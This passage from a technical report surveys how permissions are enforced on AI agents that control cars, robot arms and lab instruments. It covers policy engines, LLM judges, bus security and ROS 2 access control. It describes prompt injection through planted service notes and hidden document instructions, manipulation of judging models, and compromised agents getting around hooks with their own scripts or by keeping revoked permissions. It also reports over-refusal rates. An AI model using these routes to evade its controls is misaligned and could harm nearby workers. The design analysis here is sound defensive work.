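*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a layer of this kind built for an in-car assistant. In the system, AgentGuardUtil, one model drafts each reply and tool call, and a program checks the draft before the driver hears it or the car acts on it. A model translates the manufacturer's written policy into the program's rules at the start of the first conversation that uses the policy.

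One rule in the policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close any window more than 20% open. Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the assistant's draft only turns on the air conditioning. The program works out the two missing commands, one for the driver's window and one for the passenger's, and sends the draft back with both ready to copy. It applies the rule to the state the draft would leave the car in, so it also catches a draft that would open the windows too far.

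Another 25 fixed checks look for problems such as invented identifiers and actions the driver has not consented to. Some findings are certain and others are only suspicions. A second model, called the critic, reviews the suspicions and may confirm or discard them. It cannot add findings or overturn certain ones.

The researchers entered AgentGuardUtil in a competition based on CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the drafts. The organisers ran 30 hidden tasks three times each. AgentGuardUtil completed 80.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline. It completed 53.3% on all three tries, the measure that matters for reliability, compared with 50.0% for the baseline, a difference of one task.

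It did best, completing 90% of tries, when the right response was to admit that the car could not do something, because code can look up whether a function exists. It completed only 50% of the tries with ambiguous requests, where code can confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question but not whether it needed to ask one.

Because the competition rewarded completed tasks, the harness ignores any check that crashes, so a broken check cannot block a good draft. For the same reason, if a draft still has certain findings after the last round of revision, the model revises it once more and the result goes to the car without another check. Neither would be acceptable in the arm cell, where a crashed check or an unresolved finding should count as a refusal.

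### Errors that survive a correct decision

Other designs use the model to translate the task itself. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for software agents in which a model turns the user's request into a structured list of the data involved, the permitted actions, the destinations and any conditions. Code then converts the list into a graph, in which labels such as "secret" follow the data from one step to the next. Before each action with outside effects, a logic solver checks the graph against the policy. The check might show that the action would send secret data over the network, or save a change to the code before the tests have passed.

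The solver's answer is provably correct only for the graph it receives, so it can be wrong in practice if the model left something out. In one of FAVA's failures, the model missed a code repository's requirement for certain tests. The graph lacked that condition, so the solver approved an action that should have waited. The arm cell could fail in the same way. If an order included "stay away from the left tray until the glue dries" and the model dropped that clause, the solver would prove that moving to the left tray breaks no rule.

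FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. It blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked, but allowed only 57.7% of the harmless ones. On the two largest sets, 576 cases in all, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions. A program that refused everything would have scored slightly higher than FAVA on one of these sets and the same on the other. Nearly all the harmless actions FAVA allowed came from two smaller sets, on which it made no errors. In the larger of these, the benchmark itself supplied labelled evidence about what had happened.

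FAVA refuses so often partly because it blocks an action when the solver finds no violation but the model has rated the task as sensitive or ambiguous. In those cases the model is in effect the judge, although it can only refuse.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), also designed for software agents, gives the language model a smaller role. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, by choosing from a fixed set of answers. Code fills in the facts that need no interpretation, and fixed rules make the decision. A model also drafts those rules before deployment, but a solver then searches every combination of facts for one that would break a stated safety property, and administrators review the result.

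In one test on the AgentDyn benchmark, attackers planted instructions in material that the agents read. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov cut the share of successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. With rules developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks because the rules blocked almost everything they had not been written to cover. A factory with a fixed list of jobs can avoid this by developing its rules on those jobs.

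ActGov's solver tests the rules against every combination of facts, but it cannot check whether the model's output matches the actual facts. If the model labels a planted destination as coming from the user, the rules will treat the destination as the user's. Narrow questions make such errors easier to find, because people can test the model on each question separately.

Translation errors can also end up in the rules themselves. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written customer-service policies into fixed rules, then ran simple automatic tests on them. The tests repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer because they were structurally defective. For example, one clause told agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, and the resulting rule blocked the lookups that authenticate a customer. Similarly,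 a rule for the arm cell that forbade all movement until the arm had found its home position would prevent the arm from ever finding it.

Staff would notice that rule on the first morning, but a rule that is too weak is harder to notice because everything keeps working. In one NOMOS test, a rule weaker than the policy it came from allowed a calendar entry that an attacker wanted.

Translation by a model can still be a good idea despite these errors. With the tested rules in place, the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions against their rules. In a separate development domain, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful sessions. The arm cell's operators could likewise replay a week of its logs against new rules before they took effect. FAVA,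 by contrast, translates each task when it arrives, so people have much less chance to find a bad translation before the agent acts on it.

### The case for a judging model

Fixed rules usually need a programmer to write them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agent policies are written and enforced, found that the most reliable enforcement uses specialised languages and requires programmer or administrator privileges. When end users write a policy, it typically reaches the agent as plain text and is enforced only by the agent's own model. The survey also notes that fixed policies work less well as an agent gains tools. In the arm cell, the technician who knows about the chipped blue parts probably can't edit the engine's rules.

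Google's semantic governance policies let that technician write the rule in plain English. The product was available in preview in November 2026, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026). A language model compares each proposed tool call with the written rules and with what the user asked for. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the call must pass both comparisons, and the system does not translate the rules into a policy language. Skipping that step avoids the kind of translation error found in NOMOS, but leaves no fixed rule to test, because the model interprets the sentence again for every call.

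In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that unreleased results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with hidden instructions to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

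The last case is the best argument for a judging model. The agent has permission to delete drafts, so a permission check alone would have allowed the deletion. A judging model might also detect that nobody had sent the delivery robot in *AuthGuard-R* to Room 103.

Google recommends that customers first run the judge in a mode that records verdicts without blocking anything, because the verdicts "may vary". Google Cloud describes the product as an addition to ordinary access control rather than a replacement. Some of the suggested uses look like a poor fit for a language model. One sample rule accepts refund requests only up to $80. Checking that limit, like checking the arm's speed limit, only requires comparing two numbers, which a fixed rule does perfectly.

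*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) tested five language models as judges that allowed or blocked agents' tool calls. All of them caught at least 93% of the bad calls, but they blocked up to 36% of the harmless ones. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's warning that models that score other models' answers can favour longer answers and miss unsafe ones. That warning is about grading answers, so it is only indirect evidence about models that judge permissions.

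A language model acting as judge may also fail to follow a change in the rules. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to review agents' actions, then edited the rules it received. The edit should have changed the verdict in 30 cases, and the model was right both before and after the edit in 21 of them. A larger model would probably follow edits better. By contrast, if an engineer lowers a fixed speed limit from 250 to 150 mm/s, the new limit applies to every command.

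Finally, an attacker may be able to influence the judge. Google's judge reads the conversation, including any text an attacker has managed to insert. The survey calls a model used as a checker "a soft target", but still an improvement on an agent that polices itself.

### Refusals and grants in the arm cell

One way to address these weaknesses is to let the judge refuse commands but never approve them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that rewrite their own instructions, recommends a similar division. Fixed checks make the final decision, and the model is a "bounded advisor" that cannot approve anything those checks reject.

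If a command needs approval from both the fixed rules and the language model judge, the machine can carry out only commands that both allow, so even a bad judge can't let through a command that the rules don't allow. If either approval is enough, each mistaken approval by the judge lets the machine carry out a command that the rules don't allow.

Suppose the motion agent sends a request to carry a blue part at 240 mm/s. The fixed rules allow it because the limit is 250 mm/s. The language model judge rejects it because the order includes a remark about chipping, and the agent tries again at 120 mm/s. If the judge misses the remark, or an attacker manipulates it into approving the first request, the part may chip, but the fixed rules still keep the arm below its speed limit.

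Suppose the judge can also grant exceptions, and a compromised motion agent asks for 600 mm/s. Someone has planted a service note saying that the cell is locked and the supervisor has approved a speed test. If the judge approves the request because of the note, the arm will move at 600 mm/s even if the technician is reaching into the tray. A judge that rejects 93% of bad requests still approves about one in 14, and an attacker can keep trying. If the cell does need an exception, the judge can pass the request to a human instead of approving it.

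The reply therefore works for requests to move faster, but less well when refusing a command is dangerous. Suppose the gripper has closed on the technician's sleeve and the motion agent asks to open it. No order mentions opening the gripper at that point, so a judge that compares commands with the user's request could well refuse. A task-scoped rule that allows the gripper to open only over the conveyor would also block the command, but an engineer could find that error in testing and add an exception that works every time. Commands that stop the arm or release a person should skip the judge.

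Wrongly refusing ordinary commands is also a problem. If the judge blocked a third of the harmless movements, the cell would produce little, and its operators would soon switch the judge off.

### Delay and cost

The measurements below come from different machines and tasks, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But the gap between fixed rules and language models used as judges is far too large to result from differences in hardware.

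| Check | Time for one decision |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules in Jev-Guard | 0.01 ms |
| Logic solver in FAVA, after set-up | 0.85 ms (median) |
| Small classifier's permission check in Jev-Guard | 75 ms |
| Fastest judging model in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* | about 490 ms |
| Two-stage judges in the same tests | 2.8 to 3 seconds |

FAVA's model also takes an average of 18.9 seconds to do its translation at the start of a task. AgentGuardUtil took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, and used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Those figures include drafting and revising as well as checking.

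Two groups tested both kinds of check on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an existing checker that has a model read the whole conversation before each state-changing call. This checker lengthened the airline simulations by 74% and made 347 model calls over 250 simulations, while their fixed rules took microseconds and made none. Hu and colleagues compared their small classifier with a judge that writes out its answer. Review took 1.33 seconds per task with the classifier and 4.80 seconds with the judge. Neither let a policy violation through, but agents completed more of their normal tasks with the judge. Using a better model can therefore reduce wrong refusals.

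For machinery, the number of commands matters as much as the number of tokens needed to judge each one. In a sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a single verdict on a refund used 1,859 tokens. If the arm cell issued one command a second and each verdict used the same number, an eight-hour shift would use about 54 million tokens. The system would use far fewer if the judge read each order once and fixed rules handled the individual movements. The judge could still catch the remark about blue parts and set a lower speed limit for that order.

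The delay also affects the order of the checks. The arm can stand still while it waits for a verdict, but the sensor readings used for that verdict become outdated. The technician may have put a hand in the tray after half a second, and more likely after three. The fixed check against the light curtain should therefore run after the judge, immediately before the command goes to the controller.

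## Message buses that control who may send what

Approved commands usually reach the controller over a message bus. If any program can put a command on that bus, a compromised agent can bypass the policy engine and send commands directly. Some buses can reject a message whose sender lacks permission to send it, but the bus inside most road vehicles cannot.

### CAN and the 2015 Jeep research

Bosch introduced the Controller Area Network, or CAN, in 1986 so that a car's electronic units, such as those for the brakes, steering and dashboard, could share one pair of wires. Each message, called a frame, begins with an identifier for the kind of message, such as a steering angle or a brake request. Up to eight bytes of data and a checksum follow. Every unit receives every frame and uses the ones it needs, based on their identifiers.

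A CAN frame has no field for its sender. The checksum catches electrical noise but not forgery, because any unit can calculate it. If the radio sends a frame with the identifier for a brake request, the brake unit cannot tell that frame from a real brake request. J1939, a protocol for trucks that runs on top of CAN, adds a source address, but the sender fills it in, so a compromised unit can write another unit's address.

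In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee to show what can happen when a bus doesn't limit what each device may send. They reached the car's entertainment unit over the mobile phone network and changed the software on a chip that linked the unit to the car's CAN buses. The unit used those buses for ordinary functions, such as the climate controls on its touchscreen, but nothing restricted it to those functions. Miller and Valasek could then interfere with the transmission on a highway and disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

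Several of their commands worked only at low speed because the receiving units ignored them at higher speeds. These checks at the receiver limited the harm, but in 2016, with a laptop plugged into the car, the two researchers got past some of them by first stopping a unit from sending genuine messages that contradicted theirs.

An in-car assistant of the kind Afroze and colleagues tested would probably run on the entertainment unit too. If that unit can send any frame, enforcing the assistant's permissions depends entirely on the software around it.

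### Gateways, filters and authentication codes

A gateway joins two segments of a vehicle's network and forwards only messages whose identifiers are on its list. For example, it can forward temperature settings from the entertainment unit but block brake requests from it. However, the gateway can identify only which segment a message came from, so it can't stop a unit from forging messages to other units on the same segment. An attacker who takes over the gateway can also reach both segments.

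Another remedy puts the list next to each sender, in the transceiver, which is the chip that connects a unit to the wires. Some transceivers, including a range from the chipmaker NXP, block any frame their unit tries to send if its identifier is not on the list. This puts each unit's row of the permission table in separate hardware, but it only works if the unit's main processor cannot rewrite the list. These transceivers can also detect frames that carry their own unit's identifiers but come from somewhere else, and corrupt them before they are complete.

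The remaining remedy is message authentication. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the data and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. The counter lets the receiver reject a valid frame that an attacker has recorded and sent again. One profile from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership for vehicle software, uses 24 bits for the code and 8 for the counter, and together they take up half the data space in a classic CAN frame. An attacker without the key has about one chance in 17 million of guessing a code.

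In these schemes the same key makes and checks the code, so any compromised unit that can verify a brake request can also forge one without having to guess the code. If all the units share a single key, one compromised unit can send any command in the car with a valid code. Shared secrets cause similar problems in robot fleets. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate keys for each device, with Unitree's robots, where credential flaws have affected whole fleets.

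The table assumes that an attacker controls one unit and has its keys.

| Remedy | Stops it sending another unit's command? | Stops it sending its own command with a harmful value? |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Only if the frame has to cross segments | Only if the gateway also checks values |
| Filtering transceiver | Yes, if the unit cannot change the list | No |
| Authentication with one shared key | No | No |
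| Authentication with a key for each kind of message | Only if the unit lacks that key | No |

A car built to resist a compromised unit needs message filtering even if it has authentication. Neither measure stops the brake unit itself from sending a bad brake command, so the receiver must also check the command's value.

### Identity and permission in ROS 2

When security is off, ROS 2 topics have the same weakness as CAN identifiers, because a topic names a kind of message and not a sender. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robot Operating System 2* that publishing is anonymous and that a developer can watch any topic by subscribing to it, which makes robots easier to debug. The first version of ROS had no built-in security. The developers chose to build ROS 2 on the Data Distribution Service (DDS) partly because this open communication standard, which military, space and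 financial systems also use, comes with a security standard.

SROS2 is the set of tools that applies DDS's security features to a robot. These features are off by default, according to ROS 2's documentation, so the operator has to turn them on. Without them, DDS lets any program join the network. In *SROS2*, Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) cite a survey in which 73% of respondents from the ROS community thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% had invested anything. The paper attributes this partly to security tools that are hard to use.

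When security is on, the operator runs two certificate authorities, each essentially a signing key that everyone on the network trusts. The identity authority signs a certificate for each participant, tying its name to a public key. The permissions authority signs a file for each participant that lists the topics it may publish or subscribe to. Often one key serves as both authorities. A governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether to admit participants without certificates. The governance file that SROS2 generates bars such participants and requires encryption of the data on every topic.

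When two participants connect, each challenges the other to prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. Each also checks that the permissions authority signed the other's permissions file. If an attacker takes over an agent, the protection comes from this second check. The attacker can remove the checks from the agent's own software, but the arm controller will still check the agent's file, and the attacker lacks the key needed to sign one with broader permissions.

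The certificate and permissions belong to an enclave, which *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* (Cabral Berenfus, 2022) defines as a process or group of processes that share an identity and access rules. Developers often run several nodes (ROS 2's term for program components) in one process to save memory or reduce delays, and those nodes then share an enclave. If an installer ran the arm cell's motion and maintenance agents this way, each would have the other's permissions, much as if they shared an account.

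ROS 2 can now use Zenoh, a different communication system, instead of DDS. The release notes for *Lyrical Luth*, the May 2026 version, list a DDS library as the default but list Zenoh at the same level of support. ROS Index, the project's package catalogue, includes a tool that converts SROS2 policies into Zenoh settings, so operators who switch do not have to rewrite their rules.

### A rule set for the arm cell

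A ROS 2 policy consists of subjects, objects and kinds of access. For the arm cell, the subjects are the enclaves and the objects are the topics. ROS 2's policy design refuses any access that no rule allows, so the table only needs to list what each enclave may do.

| Enclave | May publish to | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | `/image` | nothing |
| Planning agent | `/jobs`, `/stop` | `/parts`, `/arm_state` |
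| Vision agent | `/parts`, `/stop` | `/image` |
| Motion agent | `/arm_command`, `/gripper`, `/stop` | `/jobs`, `/parts`, `/arm_state` |
| Maintenance agent | `/speed_limit`, `/stop` | `/arm_state` |
| Arm controller | `/arm_state` | `/arm_command`, `/gripper`, `/speed_limit`, `/stop` |

The controller will not accept an arm command from the maintenance agent, even if the agent was misled by a planted service note into publishing it. The vision agent cannot open the gripper, and the motion agent cannot raise its own speed limit. To change any of these limits, an operator has to edit a permissions file, sign it again and launch the node with the new file, as in ROS 2's official tutorial *Setting access controls*.

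A rule that denies access can fail if it comes after a broader rule that allows it. *Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems* (White, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) describes how version 1.0 of the DDS security standard checks permissions by default. The software finds the section of the permissions file that matches the participant's name and the current date, then applies the first rule in that section that fits. Suppose a maintainer, to stop permission errors, allows the motion agent to publish to every topic, and then adds a rule below that denies `/speed_limit`. The first rule already fits, so the agent can still publish to `/speed_limit`. The paper presents a policy language in which denials always override permissions, and a compiler that puts the denials first in the DDS file.

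An early version of ROS 2 split the name of a topic between two DDS fields, so a rule that listed several topics allowed every combination of the parts. A rule for `/arm/status` and `/conveyor/speed` would also have allowed `/arm/speed`, and someone reading the rule would probably have missed the extra permission. The developers removed the split in the next version, according to the change log on ROS Index's *sros2* page. White and colleagues looked for such errors by trying every possible action by every participant and comparing the results with the policy. The arm cell has six enclaves, at most nine topics and two kinds of access, so a complete test would take about a hundred attempts.

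Even a correct rule set enforces only part of the original permission table. The table let the motion agent move the arm at speeds up to the limit. The rule above lets it publish to `/arm_command`, but DDS does not check the values in the message, so the agent can request 200 mm/s or 2,000 mm/s. Likewise, the maintenance agent can publish any speed limit at any time, although the table allowed only 100 to 250 mm/s with the arm parked.

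The bus can still help by making sure commands pass through the policy engine, which does check parameters. The motion agent would publish to a new topic, `/arm_request`, and lose its permission for `/arm_command`. The engine would subscribe to `/arm_request` and be the only enclave with permission to publish to `/arm_command`. The speed limit needs the same treatment. If an agent then sent a speed of 2,000 mm/s straight to the controller, the command would fail the permissions check, even though the agent's certificate was still valid.

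Giving the speed limit its own topic also helps. ROS 2 programs keep many settings as parameters, which other programs change through service calls. Permission to call a node's standard service for setting parameters covers all of that node's parameters. If the arm controller kept both its speed limit and its workspace boundaries as parameters, a maintenance agent that could change one could also change the other.

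### Permissions copied from a running system

SROS2 can generate these files, which are slow to write by hand for a robot with dozens of nodes. The operator starts the robot's software without access control, preferably on an isolated network. SROS2 records which nodes are active and which topics each one publishes and subscribes to. It turns this record into a policy, then creates the keys, certificates and signed files. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with a TurtleBot3 running Navigation2, a common navigation package.

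SROS2 records the system only at a single instant, so it captures a publisher that exists the whole time but can easily miss a brief service call or action request. The operator therefore has to restart the robot with access control on, collect the errors, add the missing permissions and try again, usually more than once.

Rare actions are the most likely to be missing from a policy built from a recording and trial runs, and on a machine they may be the important ones. Suppose a service opens the gripper when it has caught something it shouldn't. If nothing gets caught during the recording or the trials, the policy won't include permission for that command. When the gripper later closes on a technician's sleeve, the bus will refuse the request to open it. To avoid this, the operator should act out each emergency during the trials or write those permissions by hand.

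Recording can also grant too many permissions. If a developer had a debugging tool open during recording, or the motion agent subscribed to a topic it never uses, the policy will allow both from then on. Adding permissions after each error can only loosen the policy further, and an operator who approves every refused request until the robot runs smoothly may approve an attack.

AI agents make recordings less reliable. A conventional navigation program creates the same connections every time it starts, but an agent with a terminal, like those in OpenRUA, can create a publisher at any time. A recording of what the agent did for one request is therefore a poor guide to what it will do for the next. For these agents, it seems better to start with the table of permissions and use the recording to check whether the table is complete.

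A recording is still a good way to find surplus permissions. White and colleagues compared SROS2's standard template with the smallest policy their observed system needed. The template contained extra permissions left over from a workaround for an older DDS library. The developers removed these permissions in 2018.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept some surplus permissions to keep the system usable. Robots may join and leave a fleet, and some nodes have a sequence number in their names, so an exact list would keep going out of date. For these cases they suggest wildcards, which match any name of a given form. The arm cell doesn't need them because its set of nodes is fixed.

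### Permissions that outlived their revocation

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the operator has configured SROS2 correctly but an attacker controls one robot in a fleet. They wrote a formal model of how 23 key functions in ROS 2's communication code interact. They then checked it against six requirements based on ROS 2's own threat model, using a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations. It found four flaws, all present in the three most used versions at the time. Tests with simulated and physical robots confirmed that an attacker could use the flaws to crash other robots or bring down the whole system.

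Two of the flaws let a robot keep permissions that the operator had withdrawn. For example, the arm cell's operator might let the maintenance agent publish arm commands for one day of calibration, then replace its permissions file the next morning. The old file still has a valid signature, so if the attacker has kept a copy, the agent can present it and the other participants will accept it. The attacker may not need the copy, because DDS reads permissions only when a node starts, and a compromised agent can keep its old access by not restarting.

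The other two flaws leak information. One layer of each message was signed but not encrypted by default, which revealed who was communicating with whom. The permissions files in several official example projects also contained details about other nodes in plain text, and developers who copied the examples reproduced the leak in their own projects. Neither flaw lets an attacker control hardware directly, but both would help an attacker choose a target.

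ROS 2 has since gained a partial fix for the outdated permissions. Cabral Berenfus reports that since the Humble release of May 2022, operators have been able to add a certificate revocation list to an enclave. Participants reject any certificate on the list. *secure sros2*, the website that accompanies Deng and colleagues' paper, records that their suggested mitigation entered the development version in July 2022. Operators still had to revoke certificates by hand then, and Deng and colleagues noted that no complete, automatic solution existed. Up to May 2026, the change log of the SROS2 tools lists no such solution and no change to the default that left part of each message unencrypted. The DDS libraries enforce the security rules and have their own change logs, so some progress may have happened there.

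A revocation list also cancels a whole identity. To take one topic away from the maintenance agent, the operator has to revoke its certificate and issue another. The new certificate should have a new name, because in the procedure that White and colleagues describe, DDS matches a permissions file to a certificate by name, and the old file would still match a certificate in the old name. A short validity period on each permissions file would limit the damage from a forgotten copy.

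The agent that never restarts is harder to deal with because the attacker decides when it restarts. However, the operator still controls the arm controller and can restart it with an updated revocation list. That should force every agent to prove its identity again, and the revoked one would fail. Restarting the controller stops the arm, which is a minor disruption in the arm cell, but a similar interruption would be much more serious for a drone in flight.

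Deng and colleagues also built a more thorough defence using encryption that lets the sender choose who can read each message without revealing the recipients. It runs as a separate Python library, so developers can add it without changing ROS 2.

### Flooding by a permitted sender

An agent can do harm by sending too many messages, even if it is allowed to send each one. On a CAN bus, when two units start transmitting at the same moment, the frame with the lower identifier goes first and the other waits. A unit that keeps sending frames with a very low identifier can therefore keep all the others from transmitting. At 500 kilobits per second, a common speed, about 4,000 full frames a second are enough. CAN disconnects a unit that causes too many transmission errors, but a flood of well-formed frames contains no errors. Authentication doesn't prevent the flood because every frame can carry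 a valid code.

Engineers use the term "babbling idiot" for a unit that will not stop transmitting, usually because of a hardware fault. The remedy is a bus guardian, a separate device between the unit and the bus. On a time-triggered bus such as FlexRay, which some cars use, a schedule gives each unit fixed slots for transmitting. The guardian has its own copy of the schedule and connects the unit to the bus only during that unit's slots. It also needs its own clock, because if it relied on the unit's clock, it would connect the unit at the wrong times whenever that clock failed.

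Ordinary CAN and ROS 2 have no such schedule, so they need a rate limit. A common design is the token bucket, a counter that gains *r* tokens per second up to a maximum of *b*. Each message uses one token, and a message that arrives when the bucket is empty does not go through. In any period of *t* seconds, a sender can get at most *b* + *rt* messages through. If the motion agent normally sends five targets a second, a limit of *r* = 10 and *b* = 5 allows short bursts but restricts a flood to 15 messages in the first second and 10 in each later second. Some filtering CAN transceivers apply this kind of limit in hardware.

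In White and colleagues' account, a rule in ROS 2's permissions files can specify topics, two kinds of label, and the kind of access, but not how often a participant may publish. DDS also sends messages directly from one participant to another, so no central server can count them. In the arm cell, the policy engine can limit the requests that pass through it, and the network switch can cap the traffic from each agent's computer. Both limits are enforced outside the agent's own program, so a compromised agent could not remove them by changing that program.

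The stop command needs its own token bucket. If all of an agent's messages shared one bucket, a faulty motion agent could use up its tokens on arm targets and have none left to send a stop command. Dropping repeated stop messages does no harm, because the arm is already stopping after the first.

How much delay a machine can tolerate depends on whether it has to keep its balance. A robot arm that receives its next target 50 milliseconds late will pause. A four-legged robot climbing stairs balances continuously, and Sabouri notes that the same delay could make it miss a step and fall. Where practical, the balancing software on such a robot should not share a network with the agents.

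Rate limits don't restrict what a message contains, so a compromised agent can swing a robot arm into someone with a single message, without exceeding its limit.

### Letting other programs vote on an action

Topic permissions control who may send each kind of message, regardless of what the message contains. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta for software agents that also restricts who may write what, but makes each action wait until other programs have read it.

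Each agent has its own shared log, and programs can add entries to it but can't change existing ones. The agent is split into parts that communicate only through this log. A driver queries the language model and logs the action the model proposes. One or more voters read the proposal and add their votes. A decider counts the votes under a policy set by an administrator and logs either a commit or an abort. An executor carries out committed actions and logs the results. After an abort, the driver asks the model for another proposal.

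The log enforces permissions by type of entry, much as DDS does by topic. A voter can have permission to add votes but not commits. These limits matter most for the executor, which runs code that the model has written and is therefore the part an attacker is most likely to control. If the executor could add votes or edit the voters' programs, it could approve its own actions, so Balakrishnan and colleagues run it on separate infrastructure under a separate identity.

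The design was tested on AgentDojo, a set of office-style software tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. The agent used a model from 2024. One voter applied fixed rules. In a second set-up, a language model could also vote, and either vote was enough to approve an action.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
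|---|---|---|---|
| No voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Fixed rules or a language model | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

The attacks that still succeeded affected only the agent's reply, so the voters had no action to stop. Using both voters reduced the agent's ordinary usefulness by only three percentage points. This is a much better trade-off than using the fixed rules alone, which also blocked a large share of harmless actions.

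The low attack rate probably overstates how well the rules work. Balakrishnan and colleagues created them by having a model study the tested agent's own runs on the benchmark, so the rules were in effect written with knowledge of the attacks. New attacks might succeed more often. A newer model with no voters completed 91.8% of the ordinary tasks and resisted every attack, although it came out after the benchmark and may have been trained on it. It is therefore unclear how much the voters would add to a current model.

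The second set-up also lets the language model approve an action that the fixed rules have refused. This is too risky for machinery, even though no attack in this test got through that way. LogAct's policies can instead require both the rules and the model to approve an action. With these rules, the agent would then probably have completed no more than about half of its tasks, so an operator who wanted the safer arrangement would first need better rules.

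Two details of the design would carry over well to hardware. First, Balakrishnan and colleagues say that a voter should check that the action itself contains the right condition, rather than rely on the current state of the environment, which may change between the vote and the action. In the arm cell, a voter would approve a command that told the controller to move only if the light curtain was clear at the time of the move, rather than approve a movement because the tray looked empty.

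The second is what happens after a crash. A database can safely repeat some operations, but a robot that repeats "move 100 mm to the left" ends up 200 mm from where it started. LogAct's executor therefore does not rerun its last action when it restarts. Instead, it records the restart on the log. The model then proposes a way to find out how far the action got, and the voters have to approve that proposal as well.

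The safety test used single agents on software tasks that involved no physical equipment. A separate test with six agents editing a large body of code measured only efficiency. When a supervising agent read the others' logs and passed on useful information, the group did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave safe coordination between agents to later work, but they suggest dividing the environment among the agents or making them take locks. In the arm cell, one voter might approve a movement on the motion agent's log while another approved a higher speed limit on the maintenance agent's log, without either seeing the other's decision. A lock on the arm would let the maintenance agent change the limit only when the motion agent had finished moving.

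## Where the check must sit so that no agent can go around it

On the arm cell's message bus, the arm controller accepts commands only from the policy engine. An agent can get around this restriction if it can reach the controller by another route or rewrite the engine. Many agents now write and run their own scripts, so they can try far more routes than they could with a fixed set of tools.

### Scripts with their own connection to the instruments

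The Advanced Photon Source at Argonne National Laboratory is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to dozens of experiment stations. Agents there help calibrate instruments and run measurements. The instruments use EPICS, a control system that represents each motor position or detector setting as a named process variable, which programs can read or write over the network. A tool for moving a motor may check every request, but a script that opens its own EPICS connection can write to the same process variable without calling the tool.

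Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* that any scripts supplied to agents use the same controlled interface as the tools. This only helps if the people who write the scripts follow the advice. They consider a dedicated EPICS gateway between the agents' computer and the control system more robust. The gateway offers a short list of process variables, read-only by default, and allows writing only to those that a workflow needs. These limits apply to every script and tool on that computer, provided the computer has no other connection to the control network.

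The gateway does not stop two permitted users from moving the same instrument at once, since scientists also use graphical interfaces and notebooks that may connect to the instrument without going through the gateway. To prevent this, Du and colleagues recommend putting a lock at a point that all these programs' commands pass through, as close to the hardware as possible. Only the program holding the lock can move the instrument. The lock records its owner and expires safely if the owner crashes, and an operator can revoke it. In the arm cell, a technician might move the arm with a handheld control while the motion agent is sending targets. If the handheld control connects straight to the arm controller, a lock in the policy engine would not affect it, so the lock has to be in the controller.

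One of the facility's own systems has this weakness. BAIT MCP, a server that gives agents access to instruments, sends every request to a queue server that runs measurements one at a time. During a scan, an agent can read a motor's position, but the queue server rejects commands to move it because the scan occupies the only slot for such operations. The queue server cannot detect an operator moving a motor by hand or someone typing a command straight into EPICS. BAIT MCP also relies on the agent's own program to request human approval, so if the program doesn't, the hardware moves without review.

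The accelerator itself is harder to divide into separately protected parts, because a single control system with a few million channels serves every experiment. Agents there mostly read data, and a platform called Osprey checks any write against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each.

### Five places for the check

The table assumes that the agent can run any code it likes on its own computer.

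| Place | What the agent could still reach | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent's program | Anything its computer can reach | The agent's program and every script it starts |
| Separate gateway | Whatever the gateway forwards, and any device with another route | The gateway, and the network that makes it the only route |
| Operating system kernel | Anything the rules fail to describe, including actions by services on other computers | The whole kernel, the rules, and any program that can change them |
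| Hypervisor | Everything in its own virtual machine, and whatever other components accept from it | The hypervisor, its configuration, and the components that pass on commands |
| Device firmware | Any command within the device's limits | The firmware, and any program that can update it or change its settings |

A hook is code that the agent's program runs before each tool call. It is easy to add and can check the agent's full request. But the agent may be able to edit it, and a script that the agent starts can act without triggering the hook. A hook is therefore useful against a faulty agent but very weak against a compromised one.

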